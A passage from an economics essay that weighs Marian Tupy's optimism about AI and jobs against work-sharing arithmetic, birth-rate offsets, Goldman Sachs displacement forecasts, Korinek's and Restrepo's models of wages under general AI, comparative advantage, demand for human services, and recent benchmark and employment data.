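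Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, applies the same history to AI in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). He writes that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week involve roughly the same number of working hours, though the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful. American working hours have fallen by about 40 percent since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment. Tabarrok attributes the difference between disaster and paradise mostly to distribution.

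He is right about the hours, but people also need the income. Imagine 100 people who each work 40 hours a week at $25 an hour and earn $1,000. Then the demand for their work falls by 40 percent:

| | Who works | Weekly pay | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 people, 40 hours | $1,000 each | $100,000 |
| Layoffs | 60 people, 40 hours | $1,000 each, and nothing for the other 40 | $60,000 |
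| Three-day week | 100 people, 24 hours | $600 each | $60,000 |

Sharing the work spreads the loss more fairly but doesn't remove it. To earn $1,000 in three days, each person would need about $41.70 an hour, two thirds more than before. In the past, hourly pay rose more than enough to make up for the lost hours, so people could afford to work less. Hours also fell slowly, by about a third of a percent a year. If hours fall because employers no longer need people, hourly pay is more likely to drop.

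The missing $40,000 may still exist, since AI could be producing the goods that the workers used to make. It would go first to the AI's owners and, through lower prices, to customers. Tabarrok suggests declaring an "AI dividend" and adding more holidays, but he doesn't say who would pay. Replacing two days' wages this way would probably require new taxes or public ownership of shares. Either would be an awkward remedy for Tupy, whose 2018 article credits free markets with shortening the workweek.

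There is little sign so far that employers are giving workers back the time AI saves. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, so he could now get 20 hours of work done. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. This doesn't show that AI lengthened their day, because busy people may be keener to try it, but it doesn't support the idea that a shorter week will arrive by itself either.

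### Can falling birth rates absorb the losses?

In his 2019 essay, Tupy expected low birth rates to prevent mass unemployment in rich countries, but he gave no numbers. If a country's workforce shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, it will be about 5 percent smaller after ten years (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95).

For comparison, in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026), Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers over an adoption period of about ten years. An earlier version, from August 2025, gave a range of 3 to 14 percent. In June 2026 Briggs raised his estimate to about 9 percent, or 15 million workers, after switching to a method based on flows of workers out of jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*.

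The table sets these estimates against a workforce that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. The last row is an illustration of faster adoption.

| Jobs displaced | Period | Fall in workforce | Displacement left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 years | 4.9% | None |
| 6–7% | 10 years | 4.9% | 1–2% |
| 9% | 10 years | 4.9% | About 4% |
| 14% | 10 years | 4.9% | About 9% |
| 6–7% | 3 years | 1.5% | About 5% |

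Tupy's argument is surprisingly strong on the March estimate, because a shrinking workforce would offset most of the displacement. With 9 percent displacement, the shrinking workforce would take almost 19 years to offset it fully. The shrinkage would hardly matter if AI displaced more than half of white-collar workers, a possibility that several prominent chief executives had raised by July 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

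This comparison is unfair to Tupy in one respect, because Briggs counts everyone who loses a job, including those who soon find another. Briggs expects new jobs to absorb them all eventually. He told the Goldman Sachs podcast that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so creating jobs 5 percent faster would be enough. That would be 1.5 million extra jobs a year, or 15 million in a decade. His argument doesn't depend on a falling birth rate.

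In other respects the comparison is too optimistic. People retire at a fairly steady rate, while automation tends to eliminate jobs in bursts. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs found the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good times and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Ten years of retirements won't help much if most of the layoffs come in two of those years. Retiring workers may also leave vacancies that displaced workers can't fill right away, as when a graphic designer loses a job and an electrician retires. On the other hand, Briggs thinks AI will hit entry-level workers hardest, and low birth rates do eventually reduce the number of young people looking for a first job.

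Goldman Sachs's forecasts for unemployment are much lower than its displacement figures because most displaced workers find new jobs. In January 2026 its economists expected the unemployment rate to peak a little over half a percentage point higher if adoption took a decade. The rise would be about 1.2 points if adoption were faster or if AI displaced more workers than past technologies did, and 2.4 points, or roughly four million people, if both happened. These scenarios appear in *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

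Goldman Sachs bases its estimate on the effects of past technology. Zhao Ying (赵颖) reports in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese article on the bank's October 2026 research, that each 1 percent gain in productivity from new technology has pushed a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percent of workers out of their jobs. The bank expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent, which at the higher rate would displace 9 percent of workers. The same history implies that slower hiring will reduce employment by another 3 percent. The estimate is not independent evidence that AI will affect jobs as earlier machines did, because Briggs assumed that it would. AEI adds that the estimate covers AI that automates particular tasks within firms, not general AI.

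The effects so far are small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new jobs building data centers. The layoffs go back to May 2023, according to Wilkins, and are less than 2 percent of the 15 million that Briggs expects.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The birth-rate argument is hard to reconcile with *Superabundance*. Tupy told The Hub that resource prices fall by about 1 percent for every 1 percent increase in population. He assumed that perhaps one person in twenty ever innovates, so a smaller population would have fewer innovators. His 2019 essay relies on innovation to create work for displaced workers. The falling birth rates that he hopes will hold down unemployment would also mean fewer new ideas and therefore fewer new jobs.

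Both claims can be true, because fewer births can ease competition for jobs within a generation and slow innovation over a century. If Tupy's one-for-one relationship worked in reverse, a population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year would raise resource prices by about 0.5 percent a year. According to Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), which Tupy and Pooley produce, what an hour's work can buy has grown by 2.78 percent a year since 1980. Losing half a point would slow that growth but not stop it.

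It is far from certain that population growth caused this abundance. The index multiplies the growth in what each person can afford by the growth in population, so it would rise by 10 percent if the population grew by 10 percent and nobody became richer. World population and the buying power of an hour's work both rose after 1980, but so did trade, education and much else.

A more basic problem is that the argument takes the number of jobs left after automation as given and concludes that unemployment will fall if fewer people compete for them. This comes close to the lump-of-labor fallacy that optimists usually attack. People who are never born don't buy houses, haircuts or school lessons, so some jobs disappear along with the workers. Retired people keep spending after they stop working, which softens this effect for a few decades.

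Acemoglu and Restrepo's work suggests a better version of Tupy's argument. When workers are scarce and wages high, replacing a worker saves more money, so the productivity effect is stronger. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this might explain why automation seems to have had better effects on labor demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are aging quickly, than in the United States. On this view, low birth rates help by making automation more worthwhile. This version doesn't assume a fixed number of jobs, but it does require the growing economy to still have work that people do better than machines.

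## Would general AI break the historical pattern?

Every recovery from automation so far has depended on work that machines could not yet do. Spinners took up the handloom because early power looms were no better, and farm families found jobs in shops and offices because a tractor can't serve customers or keep accounts. The main objection to Tupy's optimism starts from there:

1. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines, or their children, moved to tasks that machines could not do.
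2. General AI could do those tasks too, including any new ones that appear.
3. So past recoveries do not show that jobs will return after general AI.

The conclusion removes a reason to expect things to turn out well, but it doesn't imply mass unemployment. Tupy himself wrote something close to the second premise in 2017, that robots might make human brains less necessary.

No critic seems to have put this objection to Tupy by name. Kevin Drum and Anton Korinek give two of the clearest versions, but they address the general argument from history. Higgins (2026) cites Tupy's 2019 essay in *Don't Panic*, but to support his own view that fears about AI and jobs are overblown. He quotes Bernie Sanders, who says it is no use telling a factory worker to learn to code "if artificial labor also takes the coding job", and Bill Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who calls AI "a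 new form of labor". Higgins replies that we should expect the economy to adapt as it did before, but he doesn't explain why that history should apply to a machine that is itself a kind of worker.

### Drum: brains as well as muscle

Drum, an American political blogger, wrote *Please God, no more about the Luddites* on Jabberwocking in reply to the financier Steven Rattner. He argued that there has been only one real industrial revolution, so its good outcome is a sample of one. That revolution mostly replaced muscle and left plenty of work for brains. True AI, he argued, will by definition do anything a brain can do, so it will also do any new jobs it creates, "better and more cheaply than people". Tupy counts three upheavals, but all of them left human brains in demand, so the extra two do little to answer Drum's argument.

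The weak point is the assumption that AI would do the work cheaply. A machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person, however intelligence is defined. A Jabberwocking reader pointed out that paying a janitor $35,000 a year is far cheaper than building a robot that can handle stairs and rearranged furniture.

Drum made a better argument in Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus*. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would cancel out every gain in production and keep most people poor. As Drum says, Malthus was right about all of history up to that point. The printing press and the moldboard plow had not lastingly raised living standards, so his followers had good reason to doubt that steam engines would. Macaulay asked why anyone should trust pessimists who had always been wrong, but Malthus had nearly always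 been right and still missed the biggest change in economic history.

The example shows only that long patterns can break. Drum added in a postscript that his whole argument depended on machines becoming about as intelligent as people fairly rapidly. He conceded in Mother Jones' *Wanted conservative takes on the robot revolution* (2017) that AI might "hit a brick wall in 2020", though he wouldn't have bet on it.

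### Korinek: what happens when labor stops being scarce

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, explains why wages might fall as well as jobs. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes three kinds of economy with three short formulas, in which A is the level of technology and F is the way an economy combines its resources:

before industry: output = A × F(land, labor)

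industrial age: output = A × F(capital, labor)

general AI: output = A × F(capital, labor + machines)

In the industrial age, people could build more factories but could not quickly produce more workers. Labor was the bottleneck, and wages rose roughly twentyfold along with output. The plus sign in the last formula represents a different case, in which a machine can do whatever a worker does. Building machines is then like adding workers, and labor is no longer scarce.

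In a standard version of the formula, output equals A × capital^(1/3) × (labor + machines)^(2/3). If machines increase the combined workforce eightfold while capital and technology stay the same, output rises fourfold, the wage halves, and the human workers' share of output falls from two thirds to one twelfth. If capital also grows eightfold, the wage returns to its old level, and better technology could push it higher, but the workers' share stays at one twelfth in both cases.

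So a fall in labor's share is a much safer prediction than a fall in wages. Korinek told Greenberg (2026), in *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, that a fall in labor's share was "almost certain", but he left open whether the general level of wages would rise or fall.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, tried to work out when wages would fall. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and let machines take over harder tasks each year. (By AGI they mean AI that can do every task people can.)

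| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks, but never all | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before the last tasks go |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Start to collapse in year 3 |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail left to people | Collapse, then recover as capital builds up |

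Wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people, because too many workers compete for those tasks. The burst of automation would at least end well for workers, though they might have to wait a long time. These results depend on assumptions about whether the hard tasks ever run out, which the model can't be used to test.

The model also provides a counterargument to the claim that new occupations will keep people employed. Korinek and Suh divide jobs into very small mental operations. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result to aim for, drafts a request, reads the output and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed. If new jobs recombine old operations, a machine that can perform all the operations can do a new job as soon as it appears. The reinstatement effect would then disappear, since it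 depends on new tasks that people do better than machines.

### Can people be worse at everything and still have work?

Many economists reply with comparative advantage, which means being the producer who gives up least of other output to make something, even if another producer is better at everything. Suppose an economy needs memos and lessons:

| One hour of | Memos | Or lessons | Memos given up per lesson |
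|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| A person's time | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

If a computer writes memos a hundred times faster than a person and gives lessons twenty times faster, the person should teach. The computer could write ten memos in the time it takes to give a lesson, while the person could write only two. In an hour, the person gives half a lesson, which frees three minutes of computing time, enough for five memos. If the person spent that hour writing memos instead, they would produce only one. People can therefore do useful work even when machines do everything better.

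The trouble is the pay. If computing costs $20 an hour, a machine can give ten lessons for $20, or $2 each. Nobody who is indifferent between human and machine teachers will pay a person more than that, so the half lesson is worth at most $1. The general rule is:

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of computing × (person's output per hour ÷ computing's output per hour)

Teaching pays one twentieth of the price of computing, and writing memos pays one hundredth, or 20 cents an hour. Comparative advantage therefore makes the teacher five times better off than a memo writer, but the teacher still earns only a dollar an hour.

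A dollar would go further in this economy, since it would buy five memos. But a teacher also needs food and somewhere to live. Korinek expects that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages, because machines can't make more land. If the time price of rent rises sharply, the teacher will struggle to pay it, even if the time price of memos falls.

Very low pay can also lead to unemployment. A minimum wage of $5 would make it illegal to hire the teacher for $1, and many people would rather live on benefits or savings than work for so little. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people will have jobs that pay enough to live on.

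Korinek makes the same point with horses, which still have a comparative advantage over engines in something but lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine. *What about the horses*, an essay defending the optimistic side, answers that people and AI are not perfect substitutes, so people are unlikely to be replaced as completely as horses were. Its author originally claimed that AGI would not make human labor worthless. Some critics accepted this but thought that labor might become worth less than the cost of staying alive, a possibility compatible with the lesson example.

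### What if computing stays scarce?

The result changes if computing is expensive. Suppose companies can earn $400 from an hour of computing by using it to design medicines. Anyone who wants a machine to teach must then pay $400 an hour for computing, so a machine lesson costs $40 and the human teacher can charge up to $20 for half a lesson. The teacher can charge more than before, without being more skilled, because computing now has a more valuable use than teaching.

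Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist who developed the three effects on labor demand with Acemoglu, builds a theory on this in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would slow, from "supplementary" work, which growth can do without. In his theory, computing eventually takes over all bottleneck work but may never take over some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) summarizes his view as being that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

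In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, as in the lesson example, and labor's share of national income approaches zero. This can happen without workers becoming poorer. If their total pay stayed at $60 while output grew from $100 to $6,000, their share would fall from 60 to 1 percent, and they would get none of the growth.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption that all tasks take the same amount of computing to automate. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking and picking up objects, often take machines far more computing than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks need enough computing, people could go on doing them for a long time and keep a significant share of income, with plumbers doing better than accountants.

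The same article puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. All of that capacity could then replace ten million people, out of a world workforce of more than three billion. Computing would be scarce for now, but scarcity protects wages only while the supply of computing lags behind the valuable uses for it. If capacity doubled every year, it would be enough to replace the whole workforce in less than nine years, and more efficient software would shorten that time.

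### Will customers pay for a human?

The lesson example assumes that parents don't care who teaches their children. If parents will pay $40 for a lesson from a person, the teacher earns $20 an hour no matter how cheap the machines become.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks such preferences will shape the jobs of the future. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) sets out his case, beginning with Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanize, and the company spent several years automating its stores and cutting staff. It then decided this had been a mistake and started hiring more baristas, because handwritten notes on cups and other small touches persuaded customers to stay.

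Adam Ozimek prefers the example of the player piano, a machine from the 1890s that plays music from a roll of paper. In an interview for the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), he points out that hotels and bars still pay pianists to do a job that machines could do almost 130 years ago. Talking films put cinema musicians out of work, yet more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, the most since records began in 1850. He suggests that the human touch is a "normal good", which people buy more of as they get richer.

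These examples are good evidence that the preference exists, but not that it could keep most people employed. Only about one American worker in 800 is a musician or composer, and the country's population has grown enormously since 1850. Starbucks customers were comparing baristas with more automated service, not with a robot that can remember their names and joke well. Chess is a harder test because computers easily beat the best players. People still watch humans play, but very few people can make a living at it. Ozimek admits that the human touch is hard to measure because it differs so much from job to job.

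Korinek told Greenberg that about two thirds of output now goes to labor. If machines made everything except human services, workers could keep that share only if customers spent two thirds of their money on those services, which seems implausible. But if output grew fivefold, spending roughly 13 percent on them would keep workers' total pay where it is today. That is much easier to imagine, as long as the customers have money. If most income went to a few thousand owners of AI companies, that small group would have to buy most of the live music and other services that workers sold.

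Displaced workers could also lower pay in the jobs they move into. When Greenberg asked what would happen if AI replaced radiologists, Korinek said that many would move into general practice and push down pay there. Crowding also lowered the pay of handloom weavers, whose trade was open to anybody. Waiting tables and caring for the elderly are easier to enter than medicine, so an influx of former office workers could lower pay in those jobs even more.

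Korinek lists eight reasons why employers and customers might still want human workers. He expects four to fade: the time it takes to build and install machines, know-how that nobody has written down, distrust of AI, and laws that reserve jobs for humans. The other four may last longer, as people may still want sincere sympathy from a therapist, human athletes to cheer for, human priests, and human judgment about whether AI is behaving as it should. He thinks even these reasons may weaken as machines improve. Parents who insist on a human childminder, for example, would be turning down better and better care.

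Societies could also decide to keep some jobs human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines can do everything, though the economy would produce somewhat less. But voters and customers would then be preserving the work, and Tupy would be wrong to expect open economies to generate it unaided.

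### What AI can do now

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By March 2026 the best score was 4.17 percent, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

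A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months makes the second premise of the objection much easier to believe than it was when Tupy wrote. But the index covers only projects that a freelancer can deliver over the internet. It leaves out physical work and most of what a long-term job involves, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. Even the best system fell short on nearly three projects in five, so an employer would need somebody to find the bad ones.

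Results also vary widely with the kind of task. Tawil reports that judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time on OpenAI's GDPval, a test of common professional tasks that take people seven hours on average. That was in March 2026, when the best agent was failing about 96 percent of the freelance projects.

### What employers have done with it

Adoption is slower than these scores suggest. AEI's *The End of Work?* (2026) points out that even if AI can draft a good legal brief, a law firm has to reorganize before it needs fewer lawyers. Even to adopt programming tools, large companies have to complete security reviews, approve budgets and retrain staff. In *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson reports that most surveyed executives expect AI to create jobs or have little effect on hiring, and that employment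 in software engineering was still growing.

National figures showed no jobs crisis in the first half of 2026. Early in the year, Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* noted that unemployment had not spiked, which fits either an ordinary transition or the early stages of something much worse. In June, The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* reported that firing, hiring and quitting were all low in the American labor market. It also noted that there were more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. These figures are evidence against claims that AI had already caused mass unemployment, but they are limited evidence about the effects of general AI, which employers did not have.

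A low hiring rate is still bad for people looking for a first job. Tawil cites a November 2025 study by Stanford researchers, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no such decline among older workers. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* reports that employment among young software developers fell almost 20 percent from its 2022 peak, while employment among experienced developers held steady or grew. Total employment in software can therefore grow even while beginners struggle to find jobs.

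The essay's explanation is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and worse at judgment that takes years to acquire. It predicts that senior workers will gradually lose their protection as AI improves. That is plausible, but the decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, before AI could do much programming unaided. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably account for some of it. Tawil also notes that other researchers dispute how much AI has affected jobs.

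Call centers allow a more direct comparison of what AI could do and what has happened. Korinek told Greenberg that AI could cut demand for call center agents by 90 percent if it passed the difficult calls to people. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), found that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. The fall also isn't universal. The Philippine industry association says its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026.

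Revelio Labs also found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call center workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. They did find work, as Tupy would expect. But Higgins cites a McKinsey forecast that puts office support and customer service among the fields where automation will destroy the most jobs by 2030, so some of these workers may have to move again.
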